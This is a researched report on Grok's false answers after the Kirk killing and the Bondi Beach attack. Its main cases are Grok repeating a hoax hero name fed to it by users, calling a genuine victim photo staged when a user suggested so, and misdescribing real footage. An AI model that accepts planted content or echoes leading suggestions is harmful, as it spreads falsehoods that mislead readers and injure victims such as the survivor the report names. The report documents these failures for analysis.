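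Grok also listed respectable sources when its answer was sounder. In a later exchange reproduced in *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of conversations with Grok on X, it rejected the theory that Kirk's widow was involved in the killing and cited CNN, Wikipedia and the FBI. Putterman (2026), in *Charlie Kirk's assassination, one year later*, also found no credible evidence for that theory. Readers can therefore infer very little about whether Grok is right from the sources it lists.

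Sundar's account is less convincing on why Grok kept posting that Kirk was alive. A killing in front of a crowd is unlikely, which could explain the first replies. By the next morning, though, reports of the death vastly outnumbered claims that it was a hoax. If Grok's replies had been based on what most people were writing, they should have reported that Kirk was dead.

McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard told Mashable that after the attempt on Trump's life in 2024, chatbots responded that they had no up-to-date information. They have since gained access to the web, she said, and now answer from whatever they find, including social media posts and junk websites, favouring claims that many sources repeat. Her explanation closely fits the Mallinson rumour. Like Sundar's, it does not easily explain the denials of Kirk's death, because the most repeated claim was that he had died, which was true.

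A failure to search the web would explain those denials better. Hours after the United States captured Maduro in January 2026, ChatGPT told Wired that the capture had not happened. Two days after the raid, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked the same question and got the right answer because ChatGPT searched the web. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) attributes the error to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Grok can also answer without searching, in which case it would have had only its training data, in which Kirk was still alive. Searching for some answers and not others would account for the mix of true and false answers it gave on the same morning.

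Even this does not explain one reply that Engadget describes. Grok noted that several news outlets and Trump had confirmed Kirk's death, then called the news a "meme" that appeared to be satire. It evidently had the right information and still drew the wrong conclusion.

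## The Bondi Beach attack, December 2025

Two gunmen opened fire on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney on the evening of 14 December 2025 and killed 15 people. A widely shared video shows a bystander leaping out from behind a parked car, tackling one of the attackers and taking his gun. The bystander was Ahmed al Ahmed, a shop owner who had moved to Australia from Syria in 2006. He survived gunshot wounds to his arm and hand. DW's *Fake news spreads after Bondi Beach shooting* (2025) reports that Australia's home affairs minister confirmed his name at a press conference.

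Grok cast doubt on this genuine video, as it had on the videos of Kirk's killing, but this time its description had almost nothing to do with what the video showed.

### A palm tree, a hostage and a cyclone

When a user asked for the story behind the video, Grok replied that it appeared to be an "old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree", possibly to trim it, and that a falling branch had damaged a parked car. It added that it had found no verified location or date and that the scene might be staged. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Glitching and Spewing Misinformation About The Bondi Beach Shooting* (2025) reported this answer and several other errors on the day of the attack.

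Grok also misidentified the wounded Ahmed in a photograph as Guy Gilboa-Dalal, an Israeli whom Hamas had held hostage for more than 700 days. IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong* reproduces the reply, in which Grok cited Gilboa-Dalal's family, The Times of Israel and CNN as confirmation. Grok had also cited CNN when it falsely named Michael Mallinson as Kirk's killer.

Another user asked about footage of the attackers and police exchanging fire. The post clearly stated what the footage showed, but Grok attributed it to Cyclone Alfred, which had hit Australia earlier that year. Grok changed its answer only after the user pressed it to look again.

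During the Israel–Iran war, Grok had tended to link unrelated clips to the event people were discussing. With the cyclone it did the reverse, giving an answer that matched neither the caption nor the day's biggest news story.

### Answers that belonged to other questions

Some of Grok's replies that day didn't match the questions, which suggests a fault other than poor image recognition. Gizmodo found that Grok answered a question about the software company Oracle with a summary of the shooting. A user who asked about the abortion pill mifepristone got information about taking acetaminophen, a painkiller, during pregnancy. Another asked Grok to check a claim about policing in Britain and got a reply about Kamala Harris's chances of running for president again. Engadget's *Grok is spreading inaccurate info again* also describes details of the shooting appearing in replies to unrelated requests,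 and replies about Bondi that brought up alleged shootings of Palestinian civilians.

Grok may have made these errors by mixing up material from separate requests. The palm-tree answer is so specific about the branch and the car that it reads like an accurate description of another video. The hostage answer begins with "Yes", as though someone had asked whether a picture showed Gilboa-Dalal, and its biographical details match him.

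The evidence for this is circumstantial. Gizmodo could not establish the cause, and other errors have simpler explanations. For example, Grok confused the Bondi attack with a shooting at Brown University in Rhode Island, perhaps because the two happened only hours apart.

If Grok was mixing up requests, better image recognition would not have prevented the palm-tree answer. Users would also have had trouble spotting the fault, because a detailed description of a video is a plausible answer to a question about what a video shows. The fault is much easier to notice when someone asks about Oracle and reads about a shooting.

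### How "Edward Crabtree" entered Grok's answers

The false name Edward Crabtree can be traced to a website called The Daily, which someone registered through a privacy service in Iceland on the day of the attack. The site published an article claiming that Crabtree, a 43-year-old IT professional and "Bondi local", disarmed the gunman and then gave an exclusive interview from his hospital bed. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, lists the article's inventions, including a hospital visit by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese.

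Some details in the hoax were close to the truth. Like Crabtree in the hoax, Ahmed was 43, according to most reports, and was in hospital with a wounded arm. Some X users then combined further details about the two men. DW quotes a post with more than 80,000 views that described Crabtree as a "father of two and local fruit shop owner", which is how some Australian media had described Ahmed.

Information Age, an Australian technology publication, traced how the story reached Grok. Two users took offence at a viral post that celebrated Ahmed's bravery as representative of Islam. One of them told Grok to give the "real name of the hero at Bondi Beach", and Grok correctly named Ahmed. The other then gave it the contents of the fake article, and Grok replied that Crabtree had tackled the gunman, been shot twice and pinned him down until police arrived. It added that Crabtree had been visited by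 Albanese and was in line for the Cross of Valour, an Australian bravery award.

The video of the attack alone refutes part of Grok's account. Nobody pinned the attacker down after he lost his gun. He fell, got up and walked away towards a footbridge where the other gunman stood. Grok also put the death toll at four, which was far too low.

Other users tried the same trick with mixed success, but Grok also brought up Crabtree with people who had not tried to deceive it. Under a post praising Ahmed, it told one confused user that the hero was really Crabtree. It also mentioned him to someone asking about making a children's book.

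The pasted article alone cannot explain those replies. Grok may have found the website, or posts repeating its story, when it searched for the hero's name. The children's-book reply looks more like the stray answers that Gizmodo collected. The timing also fits, since Information Age dates Grok's first Crabtree answer to early Monday morning, when it was still Sunday morning in the United States and Gizmodo was recording those stray answers.

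Grok also seems to have adopted the false name after the correction was public, so a lack of reliable information probably doesn't excuse the error. Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes* estimates that Ahmed disarmed the gunman at about 6:45 p.m. on Sunday. By about 11 p.m., the television network 7News had identified him, and experts had exposed The Daily as a fake news site. In at least one conversation, Grok seems to have switched to the false name after giving the right one.

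Grok has no known source for its claim that the video showed a man in a palm tree, but it took the Crabtree story from an online article. Avoiding the Crabtree error required judging whether that article was reliable, and there were several signs that it wasn't. The article put the attack on Saturday afternoon, but it happened on Sunday evening. Most of the site's links were dead, and its only other story was about an invented climate agreement. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* reports that Marie-Laure Mathot of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF noticed that the reporter's photograph changed each time the page reloaded.

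Grok was only one of the channels that spread the hoax. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025) reports that it spread far enough for the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman to post a correction on X. Separately, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, initially told journalists that the bystander was Jewish.

### Two opposite errors about one survivor

Arsen Ostrovsky, an Israeli lawyer who had moved to Australia a few weeks earlier, was at the celebration with his family when a bullet grazed his head. He took a selfie with blood on his face and then, wearing bandages, gave television interviews at the scene. Conspiracy theorists soon called him a "crisis actor", someone who pretends to be a victim of a staged attack.

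Grok's replies supported this story. When a user showed Grok a genuine photograph of the bloodied Ostrovsky and asked, "Does this image appear staged?", it reportedly answered that the image "appears staged or fake". Users also asked about an AI-generated picture of a film set where a make-up artist painted blood on the face of a smiling man who resembled Ostrovsky. Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged* quotes a reply in which Grok said the picture showed no signs of AI generation and that its shadows and textures looked "consistent with a real photo".

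In that reply, Grok described a film set and noted that mainstream reports confirmed the attack, though it added that some posts online suggested otherwise. It did not claim that the attack was staged, but people who already believed that the man in the picture was Ostrovsky needed only to hear that the picture was real to reach that conclusion.

The wording of the question may have contributed to the first error, since the user suggested that the photograph was staged and Grok agreed. The wording is a poor explanation for the second error. Grok began its answer about the fake picture with "No", so the user had probably raised the possibility that it was AI-generated and Grok had rejected it.

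Other chatbots also got the fake picture wrong. Gizmodo gave it to ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, and all three called it real. ChatGPT listed "natural human anatomy" as evidence, although the make-up artist appears to have an extra finger. Three websites that claim to detect AI images were wrong too, and one put the chance that the picture was real at 99.4%. These were single tests of one picture.

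### How a watermark exposed the fake

The picture carried an invisible watermark called SynthID, which was better evidence that it was AI-generated than its shadows and textures. Google's image generators embed this watermark, and Google's software can detect it. Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* (2025) explains that the mark remains detectable after changes to a picture's size or quality, so it can survive copying and compression on social media.

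Journalists checked the picture for Google's SynthID watermark in several ways. Gizmodo uploaded it to Google's chatbot Gemini, which had begun recognising the watermark only the month before. Full Fact ran a reverse image search, and Google's results labelled the picture as made with Google AI. In *AI image pushes Bondi Beach attack conspiracy*, Driver (2025) got the same label from Google's "About this image" tool. In *Racist and antisemitic false information spreads online following Bondi Beach terrorism attack*, Taouk, Workman and Hair (2025) used Google's dedicated SynthID detector. All of these tools rely on the same watermark, so the results are one strong piece of evidence, not four separate ones.

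The watermark shows that someone used a Google tool, but not whether the tool created the whole picture or altered an existing one. A picture without the mark may still be fake, because it could have come from another company's generator.

The watermark was not conclusive, but comparison with genuine footage showed that the picture was fake. Ostrovsky's T-shirt read "United States" and "Marines" in his television interview, but the writing in the picture was illegible. The bloodstains did not match, and he had worn shorts, while the man in the picture wore trousers. In the full version, two cars in the background merge and members of the film crew have deformed hands. Many circulating copies had this background cropped out, which made the fake harder to recognise by eye but would not have removed the watermark.

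### Grok's answer as evidence for a conspiracy

Grok's false denial also spread beyond X. The People's Voice, a US website that regularly publishes misinformation, ran an article whose headline claimed that leaked documents showed the attack was an operation by Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. Wise (2025), in *Article headline baselessly claims Bondi Beach attack conspiracy*, found no leaked documents in the article. As proof, the article offered claims that fact-checkers had already debunked, along with Grok's statement that the photograph of Ostrovsky looked staged or fake.

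X users had already been sharing an answer of this kind, according to a report by the news agency AFP in The Standard, which cites NewsGuard. The People's Voice brought it to a new audience with a story that spread on Facebook. A follow-up from Grok or a Community Note on X would not have reached those readers, who saw the answer only as a quotation in the article.

An AI detector's mistake, like Grok's, was used as proof. Taouk and colleagues found that the Russian disinformation site Pravda published the fake-blood picture late on the Monday after the attack, beside a screenshot from the detector, which had rated it "100 per cent human".

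Grok did not start the campaign against Ostrovsky, and no one can separate its share of the harm from everyone else's. The fake picture received more than 41,000 likes on X. Wong's *'Millimetres from death'* reports that Ostrovsky told reporters he saw such images while hospital staff were wheeling him into surgery to remove bullet fragments.

### Corrections and "Legacy Media Lies"

Users did much of the correcting. Grok changed its cyclone answer after one challenge, but the Crabtree error lasted longer. Information Age found that Grok gradually became more accurate after users corrected it repeatedly, but that it still occasionally named Crabtree. When the publication asked who had tackled the gunman, Grok named Ahmed and traced the false claim to The Daily.

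X users also attached a note to the palm-tree answer. Silk (2025), in *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack*, reports that the note called Grok's reply "misleading" and confirmed that the video was real. Contributors got round X's rule against displaying notes that vouch for a genuine post by correcting the false reply. Unlike the June 2025 note under a fake video, which had helped Grok improve its answers, this one warned readers about Grok.

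Indicator found that volunteers wrote 358 notes about the hero's identity from 14 to 16 December. On the day of the attack, more than 11% of all notes written on X were about Ahmed. These figures count every note written, whether or not X displayed it.

Ostrovsky told an Australian royal commission on antisemitism in 2026 that he had reported the deepfakes to X and, he believed, to YouTube, but had heard back from neither, according to The Nightly's *Bondi Royal Commission*. Meta removed the material after he reached an acquaintance who worked there.

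When Gizmodo, AFP, the Sydney Morning Herald and Information Age asked xAI about Grok's errors, each received the same automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies." Because the reply is automatic, it is not a denial of any particular error. It also left the journalists without an explanation for the stray answers, which xAI was far better placed than they were to investigate.

### Two views of what chatbots can do

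Hammond Pearce, a senior lecturer in computer science at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that every current chatbot is at risk of getting facts wrong but that "Grok is more than others". He pointed to its close connection with X, its lighter content moderation, and instructions that steer it towards "politically incorrect" claims and distrust of mainstream media.

Grok's presence on X explains the Bondi errors better than distrust of mainstream media does. It certainly exposed Grok to people who wanted it to repeat the Crabtree story. But Grok cited CNN and The Times of Israel for its answer about the hostage, and it accepted mainstream reports that the attack was real. Pearce gave no figures for his comparison with other chatbots, and the fake-blood picture fooled all four chatbots that Gizmodo reported on.

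He also said that no known technique is guaranteed to end such falsehoods. In his view, how much they matter depends on how uncritically people accept chatbots' answers.

Researchers whose views AFP summarised said AI tools can help professional fact-checkers quickly work out where a picture was taken and spot visual clues to whether it is authentic, but cannot replace trained people. A fact-checker who gets a wrong location from a chatbot can check it against maps and other footage before publishing, whereas Grok posts its first answer publicly on X.
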